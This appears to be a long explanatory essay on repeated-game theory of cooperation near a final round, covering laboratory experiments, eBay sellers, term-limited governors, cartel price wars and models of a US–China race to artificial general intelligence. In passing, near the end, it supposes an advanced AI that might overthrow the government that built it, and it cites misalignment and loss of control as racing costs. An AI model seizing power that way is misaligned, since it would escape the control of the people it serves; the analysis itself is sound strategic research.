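Reuben and Suetens (2011), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, directly tested how people play when they can recognise the last round. In 2007, 180 people at Tilburg University each played one repeated game in fixed pairs, with a 0.6 probability of continuing after each round. In every round, one player moved first and the other replied. If one defected and the other cooperated, the defector got 33 points and the cooperator got 10. If both cooperated they got 22 each, and if both defected they got 15 each.

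A third of the pairs chose without knowing whether the round was the last, and gave one instruction in case it was and another in case it wasn't. Second movers gave four instructions, because theirs also depended on whether the first mover cooperated or defected. The computer then carried out the instructions that applied. Reuben and Suetens could therefore see what the same person would do, at the same moment, in a last round and in an earlier one.

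The design is useful because it separates two explanations for why cooperation usually collapses at the end. Some people may defect because they have nothing more to gain from cooperating. Others may be willing to cooperate but expect to be cheated. A second mover who defects in the last round after the first mover has cooperated can't be acting out of fear of being cheated.

To check whether these instructions were realistic, Reuben and Suetens told the other pairs before each round whether it was the last. In half of those pairs, the second mover still had to give instructions for both possible moves, while the other half played without giving any.

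| How people made their choices | Cooperation in earlier rounds | Cooperation in the last round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions for both cases | 48% | 15% |
| Told whether it was the last round, second mover gave instructions | 39% | 25% |
| Told whether it was the last round, played normally | 42% | 20% |

Cooperation fell in all three groups, though the evidence is weak for the group that played normally. The differences between the groups were not significant. Among those who gave instructions for both cases, the gap between the cases was already there in the first round, before anyone had been cheated.

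Second movers mostly fell into two types. Of their instructions, 44 per cent were to defect whatever happened, and 33 per cent were to return cooperation in earlier rounds but defect in the last, which Reuben and Suetens call reputation building. Only 6 per cent were to return cooperation throughout, and 5 per cent were to always cooperate. Reputation builders made 57 per cent of all the second movers' cooperative moves, while those who always returned cooperation and those who always cooperated made 31 per cent between them. These shares come from only 30 second movers, so 6 per cent is about two people.

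First movers expected second movers to defect in the last round, and in 42 per cent of cases they chose to cooperate if the game would continue and to defect if it wouldn't. Reuben and Suetens attribute slightly more than half of the fall in cooperation to first movers who expected to be cheated, and about 40 per cent to second movers who had been cooperating for strategic reasons. Hardly any of the fall came from second movers reacting to more defection by first movers.

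The experiment is less useful for testing the threshold, because Reuben and Suetens deliberately set δ at 0.6, just below the threshold of 0.61 for these payoffs. Selfish players who all know each other to be selfish should therefore never have cooperated, even in the earlier rounds. Cooperation made sense only for someone who hoped the partner might still cooperate at the end.

Reuben and Suetens calculate that, under simplifying assumptions, building a reputation is worthwhile for a second mover if more than 2.8 per cent of first movers return cooperation even in the last round. The figure is so low because δ, the probability of another round, is almost at the threshold for cooperation. At δ = 0.4, the same formula requires about 35 per cent. A small share of such first movers can therefore make up for a δ slightly below the threshold, but not for one far below it.

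In rounds before the last, first movers cooperated 79 per cent of the time if the second mover had cooperated in the previous round, and 28 per cent if not. Given these responses, a second mover could expect to earn 48.0 points by building a reputation and 48.1 by always defecting, so the reward for cooperating roughly offset the points given up by not defecting.

### Sellers and governors near the end

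Outside the laboratory, it is much harder to tell whether people behave worse because they know the end is near. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed eBay sellers through their feedback histories. Just before leaving the site, sellers received more negative feedback than their lifetime average, as one would expect if they stopped taking care once they no longer needed a good reputation.

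But the causation could also run the other way. Cabral and Hortacsu found that when a seller first received negative feedback, weekly sales went from growing at 5 per cent to shrinking at 8 per cent, and that sellers with lower reputations were more likely to leave. A run of complaints may therefore have driven out some sellers who had no plan to leave when they made the sales in question. An illness or a failing supplier could also cause both the complaints and the departure.

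Leaving eBay may not be a last round, because sellers with bad records may come back under a new identity, as Cabral and Hortacsu (2004) point out in an earlier version of the paper. Buyers usually don't know when a seller plans to leave, so they go on trusting the seller. This makes the market more like Salmi's game of private leaving dates than a die that both players can see. With the running payoffs, a trusting partner gets 0 in the last round, while one who recognised the end would also defect and get 1.

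After an eBay seller's first negative rating, the next ones arrived 25 per cent faster. Sellers may have taken less care because they had less reputation left to protect, though a seller whose service was getting worse for other reasons would show the same pattern. If the first explanation is right, restraint can weaken well before the end among people who already have a bad reputation.

Term limits provide a cleaner test, because the law sets a governor's last term regardless of how well the governor has behaved. In *Does Electoral Accountability Affect Economic Policy Choices?* (1995), Timothy Besley and Anne Case used data from 1950 to 1986 to compare US governors who could run again with those who could not. Under Democratic governors, taxes and spending were higher and state incomes were lower when the governor was barred from running again.

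This is better evidence that a last term changes behaviour, but it doesn't show that governors were cheating. Some may have believed in higher spending all along and held back only because voters disliked paying for it. Governors in a final term have also often won re-election already, so they may be more experienced or popular than the others. The term may not be the last round of a political career either, since a former governor can run for the Senate. And governors know from the start of the term when it will end, so the comparison can't show what would happen if the last term came without warning.

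### Who still cooperates in a last round

In both kinds of evidence, some people behave well to the end. Reuben and Suetens (2018), in *Instrumental Reciprocity as an Error*, studied such people more closely. In their experiment, 142 Northwestern University students played a game that was equally likely to last one round or two. One player again moved first. If there was a second round, both players knew it was the last.

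In the last round, a second mover who cared only about money did better to defect, whatever they believed about the first mover. Defecting on a cooperator earned 50 points, while mutual cooperation earned each player 37 points in one version and 30 in the other. A second mover who returned cooperation therefore gave up 13 or 20 points. In the last five of 16 games, second movers returned cooperation in the last round 19 per cent of the time in both versions.

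The higher cost reduced the more calculating kind of cooperation. Second movers returned cooperation in the first round and defected in the second 19 per cent of the time when cooperating cost less, but 6 per cent of the time when it cost more. The share who returned cooperation in both rounds was 14 per cent in both versions. These people seem to follow a rule that doesn't depend much on what it costs them, at least within this narrow range.

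Players who cooperated only in the first round were also losing money, and 15 games of practice didn't change their behaviour. Reuben and Suetens suggest that people may apply a habit from everyday life, where treating someone well usually benefits you if you might meet again. That would make ordinary rounds somewhat safer than theory implies, but not the last round, because the habit includes defecting there.

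Even the 19 per cent overstates how much cooperation to expect, because these second movers already knew the first move, whereas someone has to cooperate first without knowing the reply. In the last round of the Tilburg experiment, first movers cooperated 19 per cent of the time, and second movers returned that cooperation 21 per cent of the time. If the two were independent, both players would cooperate in about 4 per cent of last rounds, compared with 27 per cent of earlier ones.

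The stakes were also tiny. At Tilburg, a second mover who returned cooperation in the last round gave up €1.65. Many people would pay that to feel they had behaved decently, so the result is little evidence of what they would do with a thousand times as much at stake. A government also has to answer for the safety of its citizens. Its leaders might keep a personal promise to their own disadvantage and still feel obliged to break a national one, especially if they expected the other side to break its promise too.

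Larger stakes could also strengthen restraint. Cheating at Tilburg cost the victim €1.80, which is easy to excuse. A leader who could gain a decisive advantage only by ruining another country might hesitate more than a student in the experiment did. Neither experiment varied the harm done by defection on anything like this scale, so we can't tell from them which effect would be stronger.

Letting one side see what the other has done before choosing seems to help cooperation in the last round. In the last round at Tilburg, second movers cooperated 21 per cent of the time after the first mover had cooperated and 6 per cent after a defection. Inspections could give rival governments a similar chance to respond to restraint, if the side that held back first could survive misjudging the other.

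## When the last encounter is far larger than the others

In the games so far, the last round has been worth no more than any other, but a decisive encounter over AI would be worth far more. Suppose its payoffs are the ordinary ones multiplied by k, the stakes ratio. If k is 100, a player who defects on a cooperator gets 500 instead of 5, and players who both cooperate get 300 each instead of 3. How much this weakens restraint depends on whether players recognise before they move that the stakes are higher, and on whether more rounds follow.

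### An encounter that nobody recognises

Suppose each round has a chance h of being the decisive encounter, which also ends the game, and players find out only after they have moved. A round is then worth on average δ + hk times an ordinary one, or 10.9 times when δ = 0.9, h = 0.1 and k = 100. Cheating a grim-trigger partner gains 2 × 10.9 now and loses 2 × 10.9 in each later round, so the 10.9 cancels and the threshold for δ is still 0.5. The risk-dominance threshold stays at 0.6 for the same reason.

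Huge stakes make no difference here because the chance that the present round is the decisive one is only one in ten. A player who cheats now will probably face the decisive round later, with a partner who no longer cooperates.

Rivals with a great deal at stake in the last encounter may stop cooperating on a vague warning that would hardly matter in ordinary relations. With equal stakes, players can keep cooperating in a round that has a 90 per cent chance of being the last, as long as the chance then drops to 10 per cent for every later round. With k = 100, they can do so only if the first chance is no more than about 52 per cent. Once the decisive encounter is clearly more likely to be happening now than later, a player has more to gain than to lose by cheating.

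### An encounter that players recognise

If players recognise the decisive encounter and nothing follows it, no value of δ can keep them cooperating in it, just as in any other last round that they recognise. When k is large, they lose many more points by both defecting. With δ = 0.9 and k = 100, players who cooperate until the decisive encounter and then both defect can expect 127 points each, compared with 327 if they cooperate to the end.

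Ordinary relations might also outlast the encounter. Let q be the chance that they do, whatever the players choose in it. (Here q has nothing to do with noticing breaches.) If relations survive, ordinary rounds follow with the usual continuation probability, so a player who cheats in the decisive encounter can expect to lose R − P in q/(1 − δ) later rounds. Restraint therefore needs

k(T − R) ≤ q(R − P)/(1 − δ).

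In the running game T − R and R − P are both 2, so k can be no larger than the number of ordinary rounds that players expect after the encounter:

| Continuation probability | Largest k if q = 1 | Largest k if q = 0.5 | Largest k if q = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 25 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50 | 10 |

A δ of 0.98 roughly describes rivals who respond to breaches within a month and face a yearly hazard of 20 per cent. Fifty rounds then last about four years. If relations are certain to survive, the threat of losing them can outweigh a prize worth four years of ordinary temptations, but if the chance of survival is one in ten, it can outweigh only five months' worth. Responding faster doesn't raise these limits, because each round is then shorter and the same prize equals more rounds' worth of temptation.

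The formula also assumes that a player who wins by cheating is as easy to punish as before. Suppose relations are certain to continue, but the loser can retaliate only with probability s and otherwise has to keep cooperating while the winner exploits it. The winner then averages 5 − 4s points a round, compared with 3 for a player who held back. If s is 0.75, the winner averages only 1 point a round less than that player, which halves the largest k. If s is 0.5, the two averages are equal, so even a small prize is worth taking.

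### Many counterparts

A government or company usually deals with more than one other party. Suppose that N counterparts each play an ordinary round with it in every period, and that all of them would punish a breach against any one of them. The cheat then loses R − P with each, so the condition becomes

k(T − R) ≤ N × q(R − P)/(1 − δ).

With δ = 0.98 and q = 0.1, having ten counterparts raises the largest k from 5 to 50. This is the best argument for relying on reputation when the stakes are high, because a state that could ruin one rival may still want to trade with everyone else.

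Extra counterparts add deterrence only if they are bystanders to the cheating. If the actor can cheat all ten at once, its gain is also ten times larger, and the limit falls back to 5. A decisive winner may also no longer need its counterparts. Each punishes by withholding cooperation worth 2 points a round, but a winner that can now supply most of those benefits itself might lose only 0.2. Ten counterparts would then deter it no better than one did before. Extra counterparts also help little if the advantage that disarms one disarms the rest. A hundred counterparts with a q of 0.001 provide no more deterrence than one with a q of 0.1.

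### Payoffs that don't scale together

All these results assume that the decisive encounter multiplies every payoff by the same k, but the payoff for defecting alone could easily grow faster than the benefit of mutual restraint. If a player who defects alone in the unrecognised encounter with k = 100 gets 2,300 instead of 500, the grim-trigger threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.9.

Cooperating alone in the decisive encounter could also be ruinous. At δ = 0.9, if a lone cooperator lost more than about 1,600 points there instead of getting 0, cooperation would still be an equilibrium but would no longer be risk dominant.

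Another assumption is that cheating in ordinary rounds gives no advantage in the decisive one. If it does, a large k can destroy restraint long before the decisive encounter. Suppose players will recognise that encounter, nothing follows it, and δ is 0.98. A player who cheats in an ordinary round gains 2 points at once and can expect to lose 98 in later ordinary rounds, so cheating is worthwhile only if it adds more than 96 points to the player's result in the decisive encounter. With k = 1,000, each player gets 1,000 points in that encounter if both defect, so a breach that improved the cheat's result by 10 per cent would add 100 points and be worth making.

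Partners also have to discover such a breach while they can still respond. If they learn of a secret military or research programme only when its owner uses it in the decisive encounter, the owner loses nothing in the ordinary rounds and keeps the whole advantage.

### Cartels in a boom

Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, study unusually large temptations in cartels. Firms in their model keep prices high by threatening a price war, and they see how strong demand is before setting their prices. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market for one period, after which competition wipes out everyone's profits for good. With N firms, undercutting multiplies a firm's profit for that period by almost N, so it is most tempting when demand is high. The punishment doesn't grow with demand, because it is the loss of average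 future profits and the model assumes that today's demand doesn't affect tomorrow's.

When demand is high enough, the firms can no longer sustain the monopoly price. But like the firms in Dal Bó's model, they can still agree on a lower one.

For example, suppose two firms have a δ of 0.8 and normally earn 1 each. One period in ten is a boom, in which the monopoly price would bring them 20 each. They can't sustain that price, but they can sustain a lower one that brings them 6 each. Undercutting it would gain a firm another 6, but the firm would then lose an average profit of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5 in each of four expected later periods, for a total of 6. If the firms could choose only between the monopoly price and all-out competition, they would earn nothing in a boom.

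Rivals in a decisive encounter might likewise be able to hold back partly if they can reduce what either side could seize. They could split a large prize into several smaller ones, each below the largest k that their future relations support. But their relations still have to continue after the final piece is settled. Otherwise, both sides will defect over that piece and, by backward induction, over the earlier ones too.

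Restraint is harder in this model when there are more firms, because each has a smaller share to protect and a larger share to take from the others. In the example, two firms can sustain boom profits of up to 6 times the normal level, three can sustain 2.25 times, four about 1.4 times, and five can't sustain anything above the normal level. Adding parties therefore weakens restraint when they compete for the same prize, although it strengthens restraint when they can punish a cheat from outside the contest.

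Larger stakes don't always mean a larger temptation to cheat, because the temptation depends on how much of the prize a cheat can take. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1984), an earlier version of the paper, gives a counterexample in which firms choose how much to produce instead of what to charge. Higher demand raises each firm's sales under the cartel, but a cheat can sell no more extra units than before and loses revenue on a larger number of existing ones. Rotemberg and Saloner also simulate a cartel whose costs rise with output. Its price falls once demand passes a certain level, then starts to rise again when demand is so strong that a cheat couldn't supply the whole market.

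Restraint is easier to sustain in the model than in a decisive encounter, because the firms are certain to meet again. Haltiwanger and Harrington, in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, let expected future demand change along with current demand. They confirm that firms gain most from cheating in a boom, but firms in their model also have more to lose if they expect the boom to last than if they expect it to collapse. A decisive encounter threatens restraint in both ways, since the temptation to cheat is at its peak and the gains from future cooperation may be about to shrink.

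### Do price wars break out in booms?

The evidence that real cartels behave this way is mixed. Rotemberg and Saloner studied a cartel of American railroads that carried grain east from Chicago in the 1880s. The worst price wars came in 1881, 1884 and 1885, when the railroads carried between 5.1 and 7.7 million bushels a year. In the other four years from 1880 to 1886, they carried between 2.2 and 4.1 million. Low prices could have caused the high shipments, but ice closed the competing route across the Great Lakes longest in 1881 and 1885, which would have raised demand for rail. Rotemberg and Saloner also cite a price war among carmakers in the boom year of 1955, and find that the real price of cement tended to fall when the American economy grew faster.

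Seven years of railroad data can't settle much. Ellison (1994) re-examined the same cartel with more detailed models in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee* and found some support for a rival theory by Edward Green and Robert Porter. In that theory, firms can't see each other's price cuts, and price wars start when unexpectedly low demand makes them suspect cheating.

Supermarket prices offer another test, because they tend to fall when seasonal demand peaks. Chevalier, Kashyap and Rossi (2003), in *Why Don't Prices Rise During Periods of Peak Demand?*, found this pattern in seven and a half years of data from a Chicago chain, but the details fit a different explanation better, in which shops advertise low prices on popular products to attract customers. Butters, Sacks and Seo (2025), in *Why Do Retail Prices Fall During Seasonal Demand Peaks?*, used national data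 and found that prices fall by only about 1.5 per cent on average, while demand in the typical category varies by about 20 per cent. Shoppers also become more sensitive to prices at the peak, which could explain the falls without any cartel.

The other half of the theory, that a more valuable future strengthens restraint, has the best support. *Dynamic Pricing in Retail Gasoline Markets* (Borenstein and Shepard, 1996) followed petrol prices in 43 cities over 72 months. It found that, for the same current demand and costs, margins were higher when sellers could expect more demand the next month. None of these studies involves a temptation close to 50 times the usual one, so they can't show where restraint would break down in a decisive encounter.

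### What the final stage must offer

A large last encounter can also protect cooperation in the rounds before it. Benoît and Krishna treat any repeated game as a series of ordinary rounds followed by an "end-game", which can take any form. They prove that the end-game can deter defection in the earlier rounds if it has both better and worse equilibria for each player. In the earlier embargo example, mutual defection was the better ending and mutual embargoes the worse one. If the difference between the better and worse equilibria is large enough, a folk theorem holds for sufficiently patient players in a long enough game.

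The required difference doesn't depend on the number of ordinary rounds. In the last ordinary round of the running game, cheating gains 2, so a player must stand to lose a little more than 2 in the end-game. In the round before, a player who cheats would lose that amount plus the 2 points from cooperating in the next round. The total loss grows by 2 with each earlier round, so a threat that deters cheating in the last ordinary round also deters it in all the earlier ones.

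A final prisoner's dilemma provides no such threat, however large k is. Its only equilibrium is for both players to defect and get k each, so nothing they did earlier can make the ending better or worse. Now change one payoff, so that defecting on a cooperator brings 2k instead of 5k:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 3k | 0 |
| Defect | 2k | k |

This is a coordination game, in which each player does best by matching the other, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Each player gets 2k more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection. With k = 100, a player who gains 2 points by cheating in an ordinary round could lose 200 in the final round if both then defect. The prospect of that loss can sustain cooperation throughout, even if the players know exactly when the game will end. Larger stakes therefore help restraint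 in this game, but each player will cooperate in the final round only if they think the other is at least 50 per cent likely to do so.

Much therefore depends on what a rival could gain by defecting alone in the decisive encounter. If victory is worth more than a shared outcome, the encounter is a prisoner's dilemma, and earlier good behaviour goes unrewarded there. The encounter may be closer to the coordination game if rushing to win would endanger the winner too.

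Even there, players might talk each other out of the threat, as they might with the embargoes. A large k makes this more likely, because the victim of a 2-point breach would have to give up 200 points to punish it. Benoît and Krishna describe an ending that avoids this problem. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma each pay into a joint account, which grows to 8 points by the end. Each then proposes a way to divide it. If the proposals match, they divide it that way, and otherwise both get nothing. An equal split is an equilibrium, but so is giving all 8 points to either player. The players can therefore punish a defection in the last ordinary round by giving everything to the victim. The cheat would gain 3 points by defecting but lose 4 in the division, and the victim would gain 4 by punishing.

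A deposit of this kind could support ordinary restraint between rivals over AI. To restrain them in the decisive encounter, the deposit would have to be worth more to each side than the k(T − R) that side could gain by cheating, which is 200 points if k is 100. The deposit would also have to stay out of the winner's reach, and it's hard to think of an asset that would be safe from a state with overwhelming military power.

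Not every player needs two possible endings. *Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoit and Krishna, 1985), which gave the first version of the theorem, required them for every player, but *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem* (Smith, 1995) showed that one player with two possible endings can be enough to start a chain. The promise of a better ending can persuade that player to make moves that lower their own immediate payoff shortly before the end. Those moves change a second player's payoffs, which creates a way to reward or punish the second player, and so on.

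In Smith's example with three players, only one has two equilibrium payoffs in a single round. The second can be rewarded or punished once the game lasts at least 5 rounds, and the third once it lasts at least 19. A player whom no such chain of incentives can reach gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, however long the game. Two governments facing a final prisoner's dilemma might therefore still restrain each other through a third party whose choices could make the ending better or worse for them, such as a country that supplies both with computer chips.

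The theorem gives less reason to expect cooperation in the decisive encounter than in the rounds before it. Benoît and Krishna rely on the end-game becoming negligible beside a long series of ordinary rounds. With δ = 0.9 and k = 100, each player can expect only 27 points from cooperation in all the ordinary rounds, but loses 200 if both defect in the final one, getting 100 instead of 300.

### Good conduct when little is at stake

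Rivals might hope to learn from smaller encounters how the other side will act in a large one. Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) tested this idea in *Building rational cooperation* with a prisoner's dilemma played exactly twice. In each round, players got three units each if both cooperated and one each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got four units and the cooperator got none. The total stakes across the two rounds were fixed, but a unit could be worth more in one round than in the other.

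Andreoni and Samuelson's model assumes that some people are willing to cooperate if they think their partner is likely to do the same. Cooperating in the first round then gives the partner a reason to trust them in the second. Andreoni and Samuelson predicted that players would do best with second-round stakes 1.5 to 2 times the first, and their experiment confirmed that players do better when they start small. In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) later let people propose how to split the stakes between the rounds. Participants moved towards the most profitable split, with about 60 per cent of the stakes in the second round, and earned more than people who were given the same split by a computer.

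When the second round is much larger than the first, cooperating early sacrifices too little to be a meaningful signal. If ten units are split four and six, a player who plans to cheat later gives up 4 points by cooperating first, but can earn 18 more points in the second round by exploiting a trusting partner than through mutual defection. If the split is one and nine, the player gives up 1 point and can gain 27. Andreoni and colleagues point out that first-round cooperation then becomes cheap talk, a signal that anyone can send with little to lose.

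Years of good behaviour in minor disputes are therefore weak evidence of what a government would do with a hundred times as much at stake. Agreements that raised the stakes gradually would be better evidence. If each agreement doubled the stakes, it would take seven to reach a hundred times the ordinary level, and rivals would need time to complete them before the decisive encounter.

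## Models in which the arrival of advanced AI ends the game

In a real race to build advanced AI, coming first may be worth a great deal, while racing may make the result more dangerous for everyone. The decisive payoffs are therefore unlikely to differ from the ordinary ones only in size. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models such a race between two countries, with the United States and China in mind. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all tasks of economic or military importance. In the model, AGI may arrive at random in any round, which ends the game.

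### Two countries and a random arrival

In each round, both countries choose between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated one that gives less weight to reducing risks. The game then ends if AGI arrives, which happens at random. Abraham and colleagues write p for the probability that it does not arrive, so their p is the continuation probability, δ.

If AGI arrives, the country that developed it gets A and the other gets B. Countries that chose the same pace are equally likely to be first. If only one accelerated, the other is first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either country accelerated, the AGI is riskier and both also lose c, which covers misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

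If AGI does not arrive, each country earns something from ordinary progress in AI. The table gives the payoff to the country on the left, with the numbers for a worked example in brackets.

| | Other keeps to baseline | Other accelerates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | C (3) | E (0) |
| Accelerate | F (5) | D (1) |

Suppose also that being first is worth 100 more than being second (A − B = 100), that x is 0.3 and that c is 5. If AGI were certain to arrive this round, a country that accelerated while its rival kept to the baseline would raise its chance of being first from 50 to 70 per cent. It would gain (0.5 − x)(A − B) = 20 on average and lose 5 by accelerating, so both countries would accelerate. Each would then still have an even chance of being first but would be 5 worse off, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If c were above 20, each country would do best to keep to the baseline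 if its rival did too, and they would only have to trust each other.

### What a random arrival can support

In the simplest repeated version, each country picks one pace and keeps to it until AGI arrives, whatever the other does. Both can then stay at the baseline only if

(1 − δ)/δ × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

In the example, the left side is positive and the right side is −2, so the condition fails at every δ. Repetition doesn't sustain restraint, because a country that accelerates earns more in ordinary rounds, has a better chance of being first, and faces no response.

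Now suppose that the countries play grim trigger, so that both accelerate for ever after a breach. Restraint holds if

c + δ/(1 − δ) × (C − D) > (1 − δ)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + δ(F − D).

The left side is how much better permanent restraint is than permanent racing. The right side is what a country gains, in one round, from racing while its rival still holds back. With the example's numbers, this becomes

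5 + 2δ/(1 − δ) > 20(1 − δ) + 4δ,

which is true if δ is above about 0.68. AGI can therefore have up to a 32 per cent chance of arriving in each round. A larger prize for being first lowers that limit. The last column shows the stricter risk-dominance threshold.

| First-mover gap (A − B) | Grim-trigger threshold for δ | Highest hazard per round | Risk-dominance threshold for δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
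| 100 | 0.68 | 32% | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 10% | 0.93 |
| 10,000 | 0.97 | 3% | 0.98 |

Making the gap a hundred times larger cuts the highest hazard only about tenfold. A lower hazard helps both because AGI is less likely to arrive during the one round in which the cheat has an edge and because both countries can expect more ordinary rounds that racing would spoil.

The threshold did not change when every payoff in an unrecognised encounter grew by the same factor k. It changes here because a larger first-mover gap increases the temptation without increasing the punishment. Two countries that both race still have an even chance of the prize, so all they lose in the final round is c. If c grew in proportion to the gap, it would be 50 at a gap of 1,000, and the threshold would be 0.74 instead of 0.90. The threshold would never exceed 0.75, however large both became. It therefore depends less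 on the size of the prize than on how the prize compares with the damage that racing does to both sides.

### What the result depends on

Both countries must choose their pace before they learn whether AGI will arrive in that round. If they knew it would, both would accelerate, because 20 is more than 5, even though this is the only round where racing is dangerous. Restraint would be easier in the other rounds, because neither country could win the prize by surprise in a round known to be ordinary. The threshold for those rounds would fall to 0.5, whatever the size of the gap.

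In the model, racing also does not change when AGI is expected to arrive, so two countries that punish each other by accelerating for decades can expect to wait as long as two that hold back. This is implausible for a real race, and it makes the punishment look milder and longer than it might be.

An early lead has no effect either, because the chance of being first depends only on the pace that each country chose in the round when AGI arrives. If a breach instead left the cheat with a 55 per cent chance of being first even after its rival had started racing too, the threshold would rise from 0.68 to 0.77 with a gap of 100, and from 0.90 to 0.96 with a gap of 1,000. A lasting lead is a harder problem than a temporary one because the cheat keeps its advantage however long AGI takes to arrive.

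Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the chance of arrival may rise as knowledge accumulates, and that AGI may never arrive. They also stress that countries can punish only what they detect, and that a country that can't verify its rival's restraint may race because it expects the rival to.

### When repetition does harm

Root (2026) is more pessimistic about repeated play in another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. Root also models the United States and China, starting with a single round in which both sides choose sabotage even though mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that AGI breakthroughs might produce, repeated play, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and concludes that each makes the rivalry less stable. The prospects for cooperation improve only when Root adds risks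 that accumulate over time, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

The two papers do not necessarily contradict each other. Unlike acceleration, sabotage can damage the victim's ability to retaliate, and repetition is useful because players can threaten retaliation. A pre-emptive strike could damage that ability more thoroughly.

Repetition can undermine restraint in Abraham and colleagues' model too. If c is raised from 5 to 25, a country would rather not race if AGI were certain to arrive this round. Accelerating against a baseline rival then loses a net 5 when AGI arrives, but it still earns 2 extra in every ordinary round before that. If countries ignore each other's past choices, restraint is stable only when δ is below 0.71, because with a longer wait the small gains from racing add up to more than the loss at the end. With grim trigger and c at 25, restraint is stable at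 every δ, so a long future helps only if countries use it to respond to each other.

Shared danger, however, favours restraint in both papers, and can do so even without later rounds. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that choose once between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all economically relevant work. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe is bad enough compared with the benefit of winning, each state does best to pause.

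Roussel and colleagues also find that doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing rational in more cases, because neither state can be confident of winning a sprint. This is like moving x closer to one half in Abraham and colleagues' model. If x is 0.4 instead of 0.3, sprinting against a baseline rival is worth 10 instead of 20, and the grim-trigger threshold falls from 0.68 to 0.5. Uncertainty about whether the decisive encounter will come can therefore reduce the temptation to sprint, independently of reputation, as well as extend the time over which the states expect to interact.

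### From forecasts to hazards

How high is the hazard in reality? Forecasters disagree widely, and they often have different events in mind.

In late November 2026 the podcaster Patel (2026) hosted a discussion between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil, titled *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. They considered whether, before 2029, an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, will produce AIs more competent than any human expert. Erdil put the chance at around 20 per cent and Kokotajlo at more than 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation, a different event, is 2040.

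Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nothing slows development.

The table converts these forecasts into hazards per effective round (the time from a breach to the first response) by spreading each probability evenly over the forecast period.

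| Forecast | One-month response | Six-month response | One-year response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erdil: AIs better than any human expert, about 20% before 2029 | 0.9% | 5% | 10% |
| Kokotajlo: the same event, more than 50% before 2029 | over 2.7% | over 15% | over 28% |
| Christiano: AI able to overthrow the government, 1 in 3 within a year | 3.3% | 18% | 33% |
| Erdil: full automation, median of 2040 | 0.4% | 2.5% | 5% |

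None of these events is quite the end of the game. A country whose AIs outperform every human expert might still fear its rivals' nuclear weapons and need their trade. Full automation could leave several countries equally powerful. Christiano's event comes closest to a decisive encounter, but the forecast assumes that development continues unchecked, so it overstates the hazard for rivals that are already holding back. The AI in that scenario might also overthrow the government that built it, leaving no country as the winner.

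Whether a given hazard is too high depends on the prize and on how fast rivals respond. Suppose that the ordinary payoffs in the RAND example are yearly amounts, so that racing costs each country 2 a year, while c stays at 5. These are the highest yearly hazards at which grim trigger still works:

| Time until the first response | First-mover gap of 100 | First-mover gap of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
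| One month | 97% | 40% |
| Six months | 51% | 15% |
| One year | 32% | 10% |
| Two years | 20% | 7% |

With the smaller gap, restraint is possible under all the forecasts if rivals respond within six months. With the larger gap, a one-year response is right at the limit under Erdil's 20 per cent forecast, and a six-month response is well within it. Rivals would have to respond within about two months under Kokotajlo's forecast and within about six weeks under Christiano's.

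Faster responses help so much because the cheat has an edge only until its rival reacts, and AGI is unlikely to arrive within a few weeks. Responding faster no longer helps if the cheat keeps its lead afterwards, or if both sides can see that AGI is about to arrive. The size of the gap is very uncertain. A gap of 1,000 equals 500 years of the yearly loss from racing, but a government that expected the winner to rule the loser permanently might put it even higher.

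### When a forecast peaks around a date

Many people expect AI to become decisive around a particular time, and a model that spreads the probability of its arrival evenly leaves this out. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AIs at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030 and thinks 2027 is plausible.

Suppose two governments share a forecast of this kind for decisive AI, a bell curve centred three years from now with a standard deviation of one year. They respond to breaches within six months. The second and third columns below show what they will expect at each date if AI has not yet become decisive. In the last three columns, they think there is a 20 per cent chance that the bell curve is wrong and the hazard is a steady 5 per cent every six months.

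| Years from now | Hazard over the next six months | Expected further rounds | Hazard, with doubt | Expected further rounds, with doubt | Largest first-mover gap, with doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5% | 5.5 | 1.4% | 8.2 | 6,300 |
| 1 | 4.5% | 3.6 | 5% | 6.5 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 18% | 2.1 | 15% | 5.4 | 400 |
| 3 | 38% | 1.1 | 29% | 5.9 | 240 |
| 4 | 58% | 0.6 | 31% | 10.0 | 360 |
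| 5 | 73% | 0.3 | 14% | 16.5 | 1,200 |

Under the plain bell curve, the hazard keeps rising until advanced AI arrives. Cooperation in the running prisoner's dilemma requires players to expect at least one further round at every date they might reach, and from three and a half years on they can't. Cooperation therefore unravels back to the present, even though the hazard today is only half a per cent.

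A modest doubt about the forecast changes this. The hazard still climbs to about a third but then falls, because if AI hasn't become decisive after five years, the forecast was probably wrong. The governments can always expect at least five more rounds, which is more than enough to sustain cooperation in the running game.

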